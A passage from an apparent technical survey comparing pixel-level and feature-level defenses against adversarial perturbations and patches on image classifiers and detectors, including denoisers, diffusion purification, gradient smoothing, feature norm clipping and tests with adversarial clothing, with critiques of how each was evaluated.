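Of these, the mean filter is the most similar to the blur that Raju and Lipasti applied to the first layer's feature maps. It had no clear benefit here, but the perturbation covered the whole image, and their defenses also failed against perturbations that did.

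The 1 × 1 convolution mattered more than the choice of operation. Removing it lowered accuracy from 45.5% to 36.8% under 100 steps of PGD, and to 52.1% under ten steps, slightly below the network with no blocks. Without the skip connection, the network did not train, so a filter that replaces the feature maps may destroy too much of the signal.

The experiments do not show which depth is best. The four denoising blocks sit at the ends of the network's four stages, and the only other arrangement tested puts one after every residual block. That arrangement added about three points, but it changed both the number of denoising blocks and their positions. Xie and colleagues did not test a single denoising block at different depths or one on the pixels.

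They nevertheless contrast their result with pixel denoising, which white-box attackers had circumvented, and suggest that feature denoising makes a network harder to fool. But the defenses they compare differ in training as well as placement. They trained their blocks adversarially along with the rest of the network, while the pixel defenses they cite transform the image for a classifier that was not adversarially trained. A fair test would adversarially train a network with the same block applied to its input.

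### Repairing only the most exposed channels

In *Defending Against Universal Attacks Through Selective Feature Regeneration*, Borkar, Heide and Karam (2019) repaired half of the channels in a few layers of the classifier without changing its weights. Their method defends against universal perturbations, which are single patterns that cause errors on most images. An attacker can compute such a pattern in advance and add it to any picture.

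To choose the channels, they rank each layer's kernels by the sum of their absolute weights. If no input value changes by more than r, the output of kernel W changes by at most

‖W‖₁ · r

For the kernel with weights 1 and −1, the absolute values of the weights sum to 2, so changing every pixel by up to 10 can change the output by up to 20. The ranking may be flawed, because a kernel with large weights also responds more strongly to the clean image. A channel may rank high just because all its values are large.

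The ranking still worked well in practice. Borkar and colleagues used the clean image to remove the perturbation from the top-ranked half of the first layer's channels. This raised VGG-16's accuracy on 1,000 images from 25% to 67%, close to its 69% accuracy on clean images. Two other networks recovered just as well.

The actual defense has to repair those channels without seeing the clean image. It uses "feature regeneration units", each made of four small convolutional layers and a skip connection. Borkar and colleagues placed units in at most six layers and trained them on clean and perturbed images with the classifier's ordinary loss. Like the guided denoiser, the units therefore learn to restore the correct label and need not reproduce the clean features exactly.

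The most useful comparison for deciding whether to denoise pixels or features is with the Perturbation Rectifying Network, a trained denoiser that works on pixels and also targets universal perturbations. Each score is a defense's accuracy on a half-clean, half-attacked set divided by the accuracy on the clean images, so a defense can score 0.5 even if every attack succeeds.

| Network | No defense | Rectifying network (pixels) | Regeneration units (features) |
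|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 0.596 | 0.936 | 0.976 |
| VGG-F | 0.628 | 0.903 | 0.967 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.691 | 0.956 | 0.970 |
| VGG-16 | 0.681 | 0.690 | 0.963 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.670 | 0.834 | 0.982 |

The feature-level units outperformed the pixel denoiser on all five networks, but by very different margins. The pixel denoiser barely helped on VGG-16 but was almost as good as the feature-level units on GoogLeNet. It even did better there (0.971 versus 0.912) when the attack limited the perturbation's L2 length, a kind of attack that neither defense had seen in training. The two defenses also differ in architecture and in how many places they intervene, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of depth.

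In Borkar and colleagues' tests on ResNet-152, JPEG compression scored 0.670, the same as no defense. Liao and colleagues' denoiser scored 0.739, and Xie and colleagues' feature denoising scored 0.819. Borkar and colleagues used the published versions of both denoisers, which their designers had trained against perturbations computed separately for each image.

The score for feature denoising is misleading. It stayed between 0.813 and 0.819 across five universal attacks, which suggests that something other than the attack was limiting it, probably the network's accuracy on clean images. Xie and colleagues report a clean accuracy of 65.3%, which is 0.83 of the undefended ResNet-152's 79%. If Borkar and colleagues divided by that 79%, the universal perturbations barely lowered the network's accuracy, and its low score reflects the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training.

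Borkar and colleagues also let the attacker compute gradients through the defense. On CaffeNet, the universal attack changed the label of 87% of images when the rectifying network was the defense, and at most 42% when the regeneration units were. Some of this gap may come from training, because Borkar and colleagues had trained the regeneration units further on perturbations computed against the defense itself. An attacker who computes a new perturbation for every image would be stronger than any of these universal attacks.

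### A first layer that filters

In *First line of defense*, Suresh, Nayak and Kalyani (2024) proposed a defense that falls between cleaning pixels and cleaning features. They enlarge the network's first layer instead of adding a separate filter, and train the whole network normally. In a ResNet20 for CIFAR-10, the kernels grow from 3 × 3 to 15 × 15 and their number from 16 to 256. Max pooling then replaces each cell in the resulting feature maps with the largest value in the surrounding 5 × 5 cells. The wide kernels can smooth the pixels as they compute the maps, while the pooling acts on the maps.

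In their main tests, each color value may change by only 1/255. AutoAttack, a standard set of several strong attacks, left the ordinary network with an accuracy of 12.4% and the modified one with 55.1%. Clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 83.1%. The supplement shows how quickly the protection fades:

| Limit on the perturbation | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under AutoAttack | 55.2% | 27.1% | 3.0% | 0.0% |

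At the common limit of 8/255, the defense has no effect. The paper's comparison with adversarial training also favors the new layer, because the adversarially trained network was trained against changes of 8/255, but the test again used 1/255, where it scored 36.5%.

The PGD results here are less reliable than the AutoAttack results. On four of the five combinations of network and dataset in the main results, PGD with 40 steps was a slightly weaker attack than FGSM, which takes a single step. An attack with more steps should do at least as well, so the PGD settings were probably poor.

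The ablation on ResNet20 separates the wide kernels from the pooling, at 1/255 and under PGD:

| Change to the first layer | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3% | 27.2% |
| More kernels | 91.2% | 29.9% |
| Wider kernels | 85.7% | 45.5% |
| Max pooling | 88.4% | 45.4% |
| All three | 83.1% | 59.9% |

Pooling the feature maps gave the same protection as applying the wide kernels to the pixels, and reduced clean accuracy by about half as much. This slightly favors filtering the maps, but the two operations are very different and the PGD attack was weak.

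Suresh and colleagues also report that their layer keeps noise out of the later features. They divide the peak value of the input image by the size of the noise after the first residual block, and their layer raises this ratio from 23 to 90. But the ratio ignores the size of the clean features, so a network that halved all its features would double it without filtering anything. Liao and colleagues' E does not have this problem.

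On ImageNet, the layer gave no useful robustness without adversarial training. With adversarial training, the network's accuracy under AutoAttack was 53.0%, compared with 24.3% for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 from another study. The two networks were trained differently, so the gain may not come from the new layer.

The design would probably work poorly against stickers. Its 15 × 15 kernels and 5 × 5 pooling make each cell depend on 19 × 19 pixels of a 32 × 32 image. A 5 × 5 sticker could then affect up to 23 cells per side, by the formula for corrupted cells.

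### From JPEG to diffusion purification

The simplest input-level filters need no training. JPEG compression discards fine detail, a median filter replaces outlying pixels, and bit-depth reduction rounds colors to fewer levels. They can work well against an attacker who does not account for them. In tests by Niu and colleagues, JPEG compression raised accuracy under PGD from almost zero to 63.7% at 1/255 and 27.1% at 8/255, but lowered clean accuracy from 78.9% to 75.1%.

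An informed attacker can get around such filters with BPDA. According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), BPDA works well here because mean filters, Gaussian filters and JPEG barely change a clean image.

A new filter can still look strong if its test leaves out this step. *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (Yue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a fixed filter modeled on the retina in front of three classifiers. Under PGD, a ResNet50 was 47.5% accurate with this filter and about 10% accurate with JPEG or bit-depth reduction. After training on noisy images, the same network with the retinal filter reached 83.1% under PGD but 75.7% under FGSM, so the stronger attack was again less effective. The filter's advantage also disappeared when Yue and colleagues let gradients pass through it during training.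 Both findings suggest that the filter mainly hides the gradient, which an attack with BPDA could check.

#### Adding noise and removing it again

Diffusion purification makes much larger changes to the image. DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues introduced in 2022, first adds random noise:

x_t = √ᾱ · x + √(1 − ᾱ) · noise

A smaller ᾱ means more noise. With ᾱ = 0.9 and pixels scaled from −1 to 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32, while a perturbation of 8/255 changes each value by at most 0.06. A diffusion model then removes the noise in many small steps and produces a similar image that looks natural. Ideally, the noise masks the perturbation and the model does not restore it.

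*DiffAttack* (2023) found that adding more noise steadily lowers clean accuracy, since the model has to reconstruct more of the image. But less noise means fewer steps, and with too few, an attacker can easily compute the gradients. Robust accuracy was highest at an intermediate amount of noise.

DiffPure may offer little over a median filter when the attack isn't designed to get past the filter. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion*, attacked a network that maps roads from a car's cameras. PGD lowered the average number of detected road elements per scene from 8.14 to 2.28. JPEG restored it to 5.45, DiffPure to 6.99 and a 3 × 3 median filter to 7.01. All three worked less well against realistic changes to the scene, such as shadows and wet roads. Those changes lowered the average to 3.44, and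 the median filter, again the best, raised it to only 5.12. Shadows contain few of the fine patterns that these filters remove.

#### Why early tests overrated purification

The main argument for diffusion purification is that it resists informed attackers better than JPEG does. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* found that BPDA works poorly against it because the purifier changes even clean images considerably. Computing exact gradients takes a lot of memory. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) reports that tracking just five denoising steps of a 2 GB model can take 25 GB.

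Attackers can avoid the memory problem by storing only some intermediate results and recomputing the others. *ADBM* (2024) combines this technique with many PGD steps and many random draws per step, and judges the earlier tests of DiffPure insufficient. *NADD* (2026), which proposes a newer purifier, still describes full gradients as a serious computational burden. Its own adaptive attacks average across 20 random draws.

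*Keep It Real* (2025) shows how much the choice of attack matters. The first attack approximated the purifier's gradient with a separately trained U-Net and left accuracy at 69%, doing no better than random noise. The second ran for two days on two A100 graphics processors and, by a worst-case measure, left only nine of 64 images (14.1%) correctly classified. The sample is small, and the purifier's randomness causes some errors even without an attack.

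Changing the type of perturbation can do even more damage. DiffBreak (2025), by Kassis and colleagues, makes low-frequency changes and limits them by how similar the image looks to the original rather than by a bound on each pixel. *TARO* (2026) reports that a version of DiffPure had an accuracy of 0.0% on CIFAR-10 under this attack. The paper proposes a competing purifier, which creates a conflict of interest, but the weakness is plausible because Raju and Lipasti had already found that low-frequency waves get past a learned blur.

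Some of the remaining robustness comes from randomness. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) gave the attacker the exact random draws and concluded that the purifiers "lack the ability to purify adversarial perturbations". If so, they resemble the random-noise defenses of the previous section. The response maps in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* support this conclusion, since purification usually weakened or redirected a perturbation and seldom restored the network's original response.

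Results from recent tests still conflict on how long an attack has to run. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) used exact gradients to attack purifiers on web pages that an AI agent reads. Extending the attack to 180 steps and adding a restart lowered one purifier's accuracy by a further 2.5 points and a second one's by 15. When the attack could change each pixel by up to 128/255, the two purifiers still had accuracies of 30% and 35%. An attacker with that much freedom can turn the whole page gray, so if these accuracies are better than guessing, the attack had stalled.

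### Retraining, reuse and running time

An input-level filter has a practical advantage when the defender cannot retrain the classifier or wants to protect several classifiers at once.

| Defense | What the defender trains | Use with another classifier |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG, median filter | Nothing | Unchanged |
| Diffusion purifier | A generative model of similar images | Unchanged |
| Guided denoiser | One U-Net | Possible with a small loss |
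| Regeneration units | Up to six small units | New units |
| Denoising blocks | The whole network, on adversarial examples | New training |
| Wide first layer | The whole network | New training |

Liao and colleagues tested reuse by putting the denoiser they had trained with Inception v3 in front of a ResNet. At a limit of 16, it raised the ResNet's accuracy under attacks computed on Inception v4 from 48.6% to 72.7%, compared with 74.6% for a denoiser trained with the ResNet itself. A denoiser trained on only 750 of the 1,000 classes also worked on images of the other 250, with an accuracy of 72.2% under the same kind of attack.

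The feature-level defenses vary widely in how much compute they take to train. Borkar and colleagues trained their units on a single graphics card in four passes through ImageNet. Xie and colleagues needed 128 cards for about 52 hours to adversarially train a ResNet-152 before adding any blocks. The guided denoiser took up to 30 passes through 210,000 attacked images on six cards.

Running time depends more on the type of filter than on its placement. In the 2017 competition, Liao and colleagues' entry ran four classifiers, each with its own denoiser, and took an average of 50 seconds to evaluate, while the other four top entries took between 86 and 127 seconds. A diffusion purifier runs a large network once per denoising step, though it may not need many steps. With one of the two sampling methods in *ADBM*, using one step instead of 100 kept robust accuracy at about 41% and lowered clean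 accuracy by less than two points.

The wide first layer adds a lot of computation, although Suresh and colleagues argue that changing a single layer keeps the increase small. Each position in the new layer takes 400 times as many multiplications as before. In a ResNet20, that layer alone needs at least 55 million multiplications per image, compared with about 41 million for the entire original network.

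## Patch removal in the image and clipping in the feature maps

The denoisers in the previous section mostly dealt with faint changes to the whole image. A defense against a patch can instead try to find the altered region and treat only that. Input-level methods look for a region with unusual pixels, while feature-level methods look for unusually large activations. In a white-box test on ImageNet, clipping the features worked far better than filtering the pixels. When people wore adversarial clothing in front of a real camera, the better defense depended on which model the attacker had used to design the clothing.

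### Darkening steep gradients

Naseer, Khan and Porikli (2018), in *Local Gradients Smoothing*, start from the observation that patches usually contain many abrupt changes between neighboring pixels. Their filter, LGS, has four steps:

1. Measure how steeply the image x changes at each pixel, √((∂x/∂a)² + (∂x/∂b)²), where a and b are the horizontal and vertical directions.
2. Rescale the result so that the flattest pixel in the image gets 0 and the steepest gets 1. Call this value g.
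3. Divide the image into overlapping blocks of 15 × 15 pixels, and set g to zero in every block where it averages 0.1 or less.
4. Multiply each pixel by 1 − λg, with λg limited to 1.

The factor λ sets the filter's strength. At λ = 2.3, a pixel with g = 0.2 keeps 54% of its value, and a pixel with g above 0.43 turns black. The filter darkens pixels rather than averaging them, despite its name. The third step keeps the filter from darkening ordinary outlines. If a single line of pixels with g = 1 crosses an otherwise flat block, the average g is 15/225, or about 0.07, and the filter leaves the line unchanged.

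Naseer and colleagues tested LGS on ImageNet with the Inception v3 classifier. They used the LaVAN attack, which computes a small patch for each image and places it away from the main object. The table gives the classifier's accuracy.

| Defense | Clean | Patch covering 2% | Patch covering 3% | Patch covering 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.6% | 11.0% | 2.8% | 0.8% |
| LGS, λ = 2.3 | 71.1% | 70.9% | 69.8% | 69.4% |
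| LGS, λ = 1.5 | 72.7% | 67.7% | 64.1% | 55.7% |
| Median filter, 3 × 3 | 70.6% | 63.9% | 62.2% | 59.8% |
| JPEG, quality 30 | 70.0% | 45.0% | 33.7% | 22.0% |

LGS at full strength removed almost all of the patch's effect. But these were transfer attacks, made against the undefended network, and the patches were fragile. A 3 × 3 median filter is too narrow to remove a patch 42 pixels wide, but it still restored most of the lost accuracy, so disturbing the fine pattern inside the patch was often enough to defeat it. Naseer and colleagues also note that a LaVAN patch loses its effect if it moves even slightly.

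They then attacked each defense with BPDA, using patches that covered 2% of the image. The attack succeeded on 18% of images with LGS, compared with 75% with the median filter and 73% with JPEG. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) repeats their conclusion that LGS resists BPDA best. But the simple form of BPDA assumes that a filter barely changes the image, and this assumption is badly wrong where LGS turns pixels black. The attacker also doesn't need this approximation, because LGS has usable gradients apart from the threshold in the third step.

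Yu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Defending against Universal Adversarial Patches by Clipping Feature Norms*, computed gradients through LGS. Their attack reduced the accuracy of Inception v3 with LGS from 75.0% on clean images to less than 2%. Their patches covered 5% of the image, which made the attack easier, but the better gradient is probably the main reason for the difference.

Based on the formula, an attacker may be able to get past LGS with a patch that changes gradually, which keeps the block averages below 0.1. The attacker can also put one sharp black and white edge in the patch. The second step divides by the steepest change anywhere in the image, so this edge may lower g everywhere else.

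### Filling in high-entropy regions

Jedi looks for regions whose pixel values are unusually varied. It measures this with the entropy of a small window,

H = −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v)

where p(v) is the share of pixels in the window with the value v. If all 16 pixels in a window are the same gray, the entropy is 0 bits. With eight black and eight white pixels it is 1 bit, and with 16 different grays it is 4 bits.

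*SpaNN* (2025) lists Jedi's steps in pseudocode. Jedi first slides the window across the image to make an entropy map, and keeps only the areas above a threshold that depends on statistics from clean images. These areas form a mask that often covers only part of the patch, so a trained network called an autoencoder completes it. Jedi then inpaints the masked region, filling it with plausible content, and passes the repaired image to the classifier or detector.

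LGS detects steep gradients, while Jedi detects high entropy, which doesn't depend on how the pixels are arranged. A checkerboard of black and white pixels has the steepest possible gradients but an entropy of only 1 bit. A smooth ramp through 16 grays has shallow gradients but an entropy of 4 bits. LGS is therefore more likely to catch the checkerboard, and Jedi the ramp. An attacker who wanted to avoid both could use a few colors in broad areas with soft borders.

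Several other input-level defenses appear in the tests below. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, describe three of them:

- Information Distribution Based Defense (IDBD) finds candidate regions by their entropy and then checks the sum of the pixel gradients in each window.
- Segment and Complete (SAC) trains a network to outline patches, completes the outline to a full shape and removes what is inside.
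- NAPGuard trains a detector to draw a box around the patch.

PatchZero also detects the patch, and replaces its pixels with zeros.

### Why a patch produces long feature vectors

At each cell of a feature map, the values from all channels form a feature vector. Its length, or norm, is the square root of the sum of its squared values. A ResNet-50 averages the 49 vectors of its last map, so a patch that strongly changes only four of them has to make those four long enough to outweigh the other 45.

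Yu and colleagues turned this into an estimate. Let f be the clean vector at a cell and f* the change that the patch causes there. For the attack to succeed, the sums over all cells must satisfy

√2 · Σ‖f*‖ > Σ‖f‖

The factor √2 applies in the attacker's best case, where every change both raises the wrong class's score and lowers the right one's. If the patch changes n of the N cells equally, each change must be at least N/(√2·n) times as long as the average clean vector. For a grid of 49 cells, this minimum is 8.7 times when the patch changes 4 cells, 3.8 times when it changes 9, and 1.7 times when it changes 20.

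The estimate depends on the patch's influence being concentrated, which Luo and colleagues' work on effective receptive fields suggests it is. Using the measured effective receptive field and a patch covering 5% of the image, Yu and colleagues estimated that the largest change should be at least 2.2 times the average clean length, which held for 99.2% of the test images. It also fits the few extreme values that Xiang and colleagues found in their attack on the same network.

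The patch stands out more in deeper layers. At the ends of the network's four stages, the average change at the center of the patch was 1.05, 1.80, 2.98 and 3.39 times the average clean length. A length limit can therefore separate the patch from the rest of the image more easily in later layers, but the patch can also affect a larger share of the cells there.

### The clipping rule

Feature norm clipping (FNC) shortens every vector that is much longer than average. If m is the average length over all cells, each vector f becomes

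f/‖f‖ · min(‖f‖, α·m)

Vectors of length α·m or less stay the same. Longer ones keep their direction but shrink to length α·m. Yu and colleagues recommend an α between 1.0 and 1.1 on ImageNet.

Suppose 45 cells have vectors of length 1 and the patch gives the other four a length of 10. The average length is 1.73, so with α = 1.1 the limit is 1.91. Clipping reduces the patch's share of the total length from 47% to about 15%.

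The same rule is much less effective against a larger patch. If 20 cells have vectors of length 10 and 29 have vectors of length 1, the average rises to 4.67 and the limit to 5.14. Clipping then reduces the patch's share of the total length only from 87% to 78%, because the patch's long vectors raise the average that sets the limit.

Yu and colleagues inserted FNC after every residual block of ResNet-50 and after the corresponding blocks of two other networks. FNC has no weights to train, so the defender only runs the training images through the modified network once more to update the averages used by batch normalization, a step that rescales each channel. FNC adds about 5% to the computation in a ResNet-50. Too few clipping layers reduced robust accuracy, but they always clipped the last block and spread the other clipping layers evenly, so their results do not show which depth matters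 most.

Adversarial patch-feature energy (APE) finds the patch by looking for outlying features at several layers, then clips the outliers in the first layer, but only inside the detected region. Limiting the clipping to that region should protect the rest of the image, but an attacker who avoids detection also avoids the clipping.

### Clipping compared with input filters on ImageNet

Yu and colleagues let the attacker compute gradients through every defense, or use BPDA where that was impossible. The patches were universal, meaning each had to work on many images and in many positions. The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-50. AdvP is the original adversarial patch attack from 2017, and digital watermarking is an input-level defense that masks the pixels that most influence the output.

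| Defense | Clean | AdvP | LaVAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| LGS | 69.8% | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| Digital watermarking | 42.4% | 32.3% | 32.7% |
| PatchGuard, masking in the last map | 67.0% | 33.8% | 31.6% |
| FNC, α = 1.1 | 73.3% | 59.6% | 59.5% |

FNC had the highest accuracy under attack and lost the least accuracy on clean images, so its advantage does not come from stronger filtering. It also led on Inception v3 and MobileNet-V2. With a ResNet-110 on the small images of CIFAR-10, its lead over LGS was smaller (54.7% versus 33.7% under AdvP), and PatchGuard nearly matched it at 54.6%.

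The comparison tests complete defenses, so it can't show whether a difference in results comes from where each one filters or how. LGS targets steep gradients in the image, but a patch can work without them. FNC limits large feature norms, which a small patch seems to need to dominate the average. A similar limit on pixel values wouldn't work because a patch's colors are already within the normal range.

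The attack may also have been weaker than it looks. Clipping reduces the gradient at the patch, which Yu and colleagues take as a sign that the patch has less influence. But a smaller gradient can slow the attacker's search without making the best patch harmless. When they allowed a separate patch for each image, accuracy fell from 58.3% to 50.6% (both at α = 1.0), so the universal patch was not the strongest attack.

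### When the patch gets larger

Zhang and colleagues tested FNC in Faster R-CNN, a detector that proposes candidate boxes and then classifies what is inside each one. They measured average precision (AP), which is high when the detector finds most of the people and draws few false boxes.

The attacker put a square patch on each person, with a standard width of 0.2 times the diagonal of the person's bounding box. At this size, the detector with FNC had an AP above 53% against every patch, including adaptive ones computed through FNC, compared with 37.3% for the undefended detector. This supports the earlier finding that FNC protects against small patches even when the attacker knows about it.

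Against adaptive patches 1.5 times as wide, FNC was no longer significantly better than no defense. Against patches computed on the undefended detector, FNC kept the AP above 60% even at the larger size, so tests with only those patches would not have revealed this loss of protection.

Making the patch 1.5 times as wide gives it 2.25 times the area. If a person's box is three times as tall as it is wide, the patch covers 13% of the box at the standard size and 30% at the larger one. The patch image was 300 × 300 pixels at both sizes, so the attacker did not have more pixels to optimize with the larger patch.

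The estimate of vector lengths may explain this. In a detector, the average length covers the whole scene, so a patch on one person should barely raise the clipping limit. But a larger patch affects more of the cells inside the candidate box, so it can outweigh the person's features with shorter vectors. Yu and colleagues had seen a weak version of this effect when stretching a patch to four times its height, without changing its area, reduced accuracy from 58.3% to 55.4%.

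### Nine defenses against adversarial clothing

Zhang and colleagues used clothing to cover a large area because a person carrying a huge printed board would look odd. They optimized a pattern on a 3D model of a person in front of many backgrounds, shifting the pattern at random so that it would work on different body shapes. They then printed it on fabric and made a shirt and trousers.

They made four sets. One targeted the undefended Faster R-CNN, one targeted an adversarially trained version, and one targeted the version with FNC. The fourth, which they call the ensemble set, targeted all three detectors together.

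Two men wore the clothes and turned in a circle in front of a camera. The table gives the attack success rate, the share of video frames in which the detector did not find the person with a confidence above 0.5.

| Defense | Where it acts | Clothing against the undefended detector | Clothing against the adversarially trained detector | Clothing against FNC | Ensemble clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
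| None | – | 96.09% | 67.97% | 78.12% | 96.09% |
| LGS | Input | 28.12% | 78.91% | 13.28% | 82.81% |
| IDBD | Input | 25.00% | 50.78% | 56.25% | 69.53% |
| Jedi | Input | 78.91% | 83.59% | 96.88% | 87.50% |
| SAC | Input | 96.09% | 67.97% | 78.12% | 96.09% |
| NAPGuard | Input | 96.09% | 67.97% | 78.12% | 96.09% |
| APE | First-layer features | 92.19% | 65.62% | 75.00% | 94.53% |
| FNC | Features at many layers | 95.31% | 46.88% | 99.22% | 98.44% |
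| Defensive frame | Trained frame added to the image | 72.66% | 71.09% | 33.59% | 81.25% |
| Adversarial training | Network weights | 5.47% | 76.56% | 7.81% | 64.84% |

LGS and IDBD worked well against the clothing made for the undefended detector, while FNC hardly helped. FNC was the best defense against the clothing made for the adversarially trained detector, slightly ahead of IDBD, and LGS did worse than no defense. The ensemble clothing defeated all nine defenses, with attack success rates of at least 64.84%.

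SAC and NAPGuard have exactly the same success rates as the undefended detector in every column, so they apparently gave no protection. Both rely on networks trained to recognize patches, and a complete outfit may look too different from a patch. APE was only slightly better than no defense.

#### Simulation and camera gave different rankings

For the clothing made against the undefended detector, FNC was slightly better than LGS in computer-generated images, where the detector's AP was 7.59% with FNC and 0.87% with LGS, but LGS was much better with the printed clothing.

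Jedi's results show a similar contradiction. Against the ensemble clothing, Jedi had the best AP of all the defenses in simulation (17.24%), but four others did better in the physical test. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the limited realism of the 3D images. Printing and filming change colors and blur fine detail, and pixel filters may be especially sensitive to these changes.

The two measurements also count different boxes. AP includes boxes at all confidence levels, whereas the physical test ignores those with a confidence of 0.5 or less. If clipping lowered the detector's confidence in general, FNC would look worse in the physical test. This cannot be the whole explanation, because FNC had the lowest success rate against one of the four sets. A video of the same men in ordinary clothes would have shown whether clipping has this general effect, but the physical results include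 no such control.

#### Unequal attacks and a small sample

Zhang and colleagues designed one set of clothing specifically against FNC and included FNC in the ensemble, but they made no clothing against LGS, IDBD, Jedi or any of the other input filters. They saw no need for an adaptive attack on these filters because, in simulation, clothing made for the undefended detector already reduced the filters' AP to less than 7%.

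That reasoning holds for the simulation but not for the physical test, where LGS and IDBD stopped about three quarters of the attacks. A fair comparison would pair the 99.22% success rate against FNC with the success rate of clothing designed against LGS. Yu and colleagues reduced the accuracy of LGS to about 1% on ImageNet with an attack designed against it, so the 28.12% probably shows only that this clothing was poorly suited to attacking LGS. The 82.81% for LGS against the ensemble clothing also comes from a transfer attack, and an adaptive attack might do better.

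The sample is also small, with only two men, both between 178 and 188 cm tall. Every percentage in the table is a multiple of 1/128, which suggests 128 frames, or 64 of each man. Neighboring frames of the same person are similar, so they provide less evidence than 128 independent photographs. Small gaps, such as the one between FNC and IDBD in the second set, could easily be due to chance. The gap between LGS and FNC in the first set is 86 frames, which is far too large to be due to chance, but it still comes from only two people and one outfit.

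The results also depended on viewing angle and distance. From the front, the ensemble clothing had a success rate above 80% against every defense. The defenses did best from the side, where less of the pattern is visible. LGS improved at distances above 6 m, while IDBD and Jedi were better at close range.

### Other tests of input filters in 2025

Several of these defenses work better against ordinary patches. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven defenses on 94,000 images with 94 types of patches, all computed on undefended detectors. For Faster R-CNN, the average AP for people was 46.4% without a defense, 65.8% with SAC, 68.1% with Jedi, 80.6% with LGS and 85.8% with NAPGuard. NAPGuard, which had no effect on the clothing, was the best defense on this detector.

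The benchmark includes neither FNC nor APE. Its closest method to a feature-level defense is Zmask, which looks for unusually strong activations inside the network. Zmask's AP on Faster R-CNN was 62.3%, lower than all four input filters above. This is weak evidence against using features, because the benchmark includes only one such method and does not separately measure the effect of using internal activations.

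Finding the patch accurately did not guarantee a good defense. NAPGuard located patches most accurately overall, but NutNet, which uses a generative model to find them, protected the detectors better. Zheng and colleagues also found that natural-looking patches are hard to stop because they differ from the patches defenses expect, not because of high frequencies. LGS assumes that patches contain abrupt changes, so it would be vulnerable to natural-looking ones.

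Some defenses are too slow for many uses. PAD, which searches for patches by comparing image regions and their response to compression, took about 30 seconds per image, which rules it out for the small embedded devices that *PatchBlock* (2026) is designed to protect.

In *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested input filters against adaptive attacks, which the clothing study did not do. In one test, a classifier labeled images of 3D objects with a patch covering 20% of each object's bounding box. The ordinary attack targeted only the classifier, while the adaptive attack used BPDA to target the classifier and the filter together.

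| Defense | Success of the ordinary attack | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| LGS | 18.4% | 93.5% |
| PAD | 25.3% | 90.5% |
| PatchZero, trained on adversarial patches | 5.3% | 80.7% |
| SAC, trained on adversarial patches | 10.3% | 57.0% |

LGS looked strong against the ordinary attack but had almost no effect against the adaptive one. Even BPDA, which had succeeded on only 18% of images in Naseer and colleagues' own test, defeated LGS here, probably in part because the patch was larger.

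The ranking of the defenses changed with the task. In a face recognition test, the strongest adaptive attack made the system accept the wrong person in 48.8% of cases with LGS and in 92.9% with PatchZero.

The defenses' performance also depended on the style of the patch. In a driving simulator, a noisy patch reduced a detector's AP to 28.5%, and PatchZero raised it to 62.4%. Against a patch that resembled camouflage, the AP was 38.9% without a defense and 37.9% with PatchZero. LGS raised the AP to 51.3% against the camouflage patch, compared with 74.7% against the noisy one.

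The clothing study used adaptive attacks against FNC but not against the input filters. Yang and colleagues attacked input filters but tested no feature-level filter such as FNC, so neither study used adaptive attacks against both kinds. In their ImageNet test, Yu and colleagues attacked both kinds with knowledge of the defense, but their patches covered only 5% of the image.

### Where Filtered-ViT puts its median filter

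*Filtered-ViT* (Khanal, Faid and Narayan, 2025) applies a median filter to the input image, although its description of the filter as "embedded directly into the transformer pipeline" sounds like a feature-level defense. In the paper's equations and algorithm, the filter replaces each pixel of an image and returns an image of the same size. The next stage makes many copies of the filtered image, each with most of the picture hidden. The vision transformer then turns the copies into tokens and classifies them.

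For each pixel, the filter looks for the color z that minimizes

Σ w(j) · ‖z − x(j)‖

where x(j) are the colors of the pixels in the surrounding window. The weight w(j) is larger for pixels that are close by and similar in color, and can also depend on an attention map. The filter does this with windows of 3 × 3, 5 × 5 and 7 × 7 pixels and combines the results, giving more weight to the window whose pixels agree best. The optional attention map may come from inside a network, but the filtering itself changes only pixels.

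Khanal and colleagues compared their system with Smoothed-ViT, which also classifies partly hidden copies of an image but has no median filter. The table shows the robust accuracy they report on ImageNet.

| LaVAN patches | Filtered-ViT | Smoothed-ViT | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One patch, 1% of the image | 53.2% | 43.8% | 9.4 points |
| Four patches, 1% each | 46.3% | 31.2% | 15.1 points |
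| One patch, 4% of the image | 36.7% | 35.3% | 1.4 points |

Four small patches cover the same area as the single large one, but the filter helped much more against the small ones, as one would expect from a filter with a narrow window. On a 224 × 224 image, a 1% patch is about 22 pixels wide and a 4% patch about 45. Khanal and colleagues placed the patches in the corners, so only two sides of each patch border clean pixels. The 7 × 7 window reaches three pixels in each direction, so it includes some clean pixels when centered on about 25% of the pixels in a small patch, but only 13% of those in the large one.

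The reported accuracies should be read with some caution. Filtered-ViT's clean accuracy falls from 85.1% in the test with one small patch to 67.5% in the test with one large patch. Clean images contain no patch, so this accuracy should be the same in every test. The attacks also did not take the median filter into account.

In a vision transformer, filtering the tokens would be the counterpart of filtering the feature maps. *STRAP-ViT* does this by separating out some of the tokens and applying random transformations to them. A fair comparison between filtering the image and filtering the tokens would require running Filtered-ViT's median filter on both, with the same attacker and the same loss of clean accuracy.

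## Guarantees against patches at different depths

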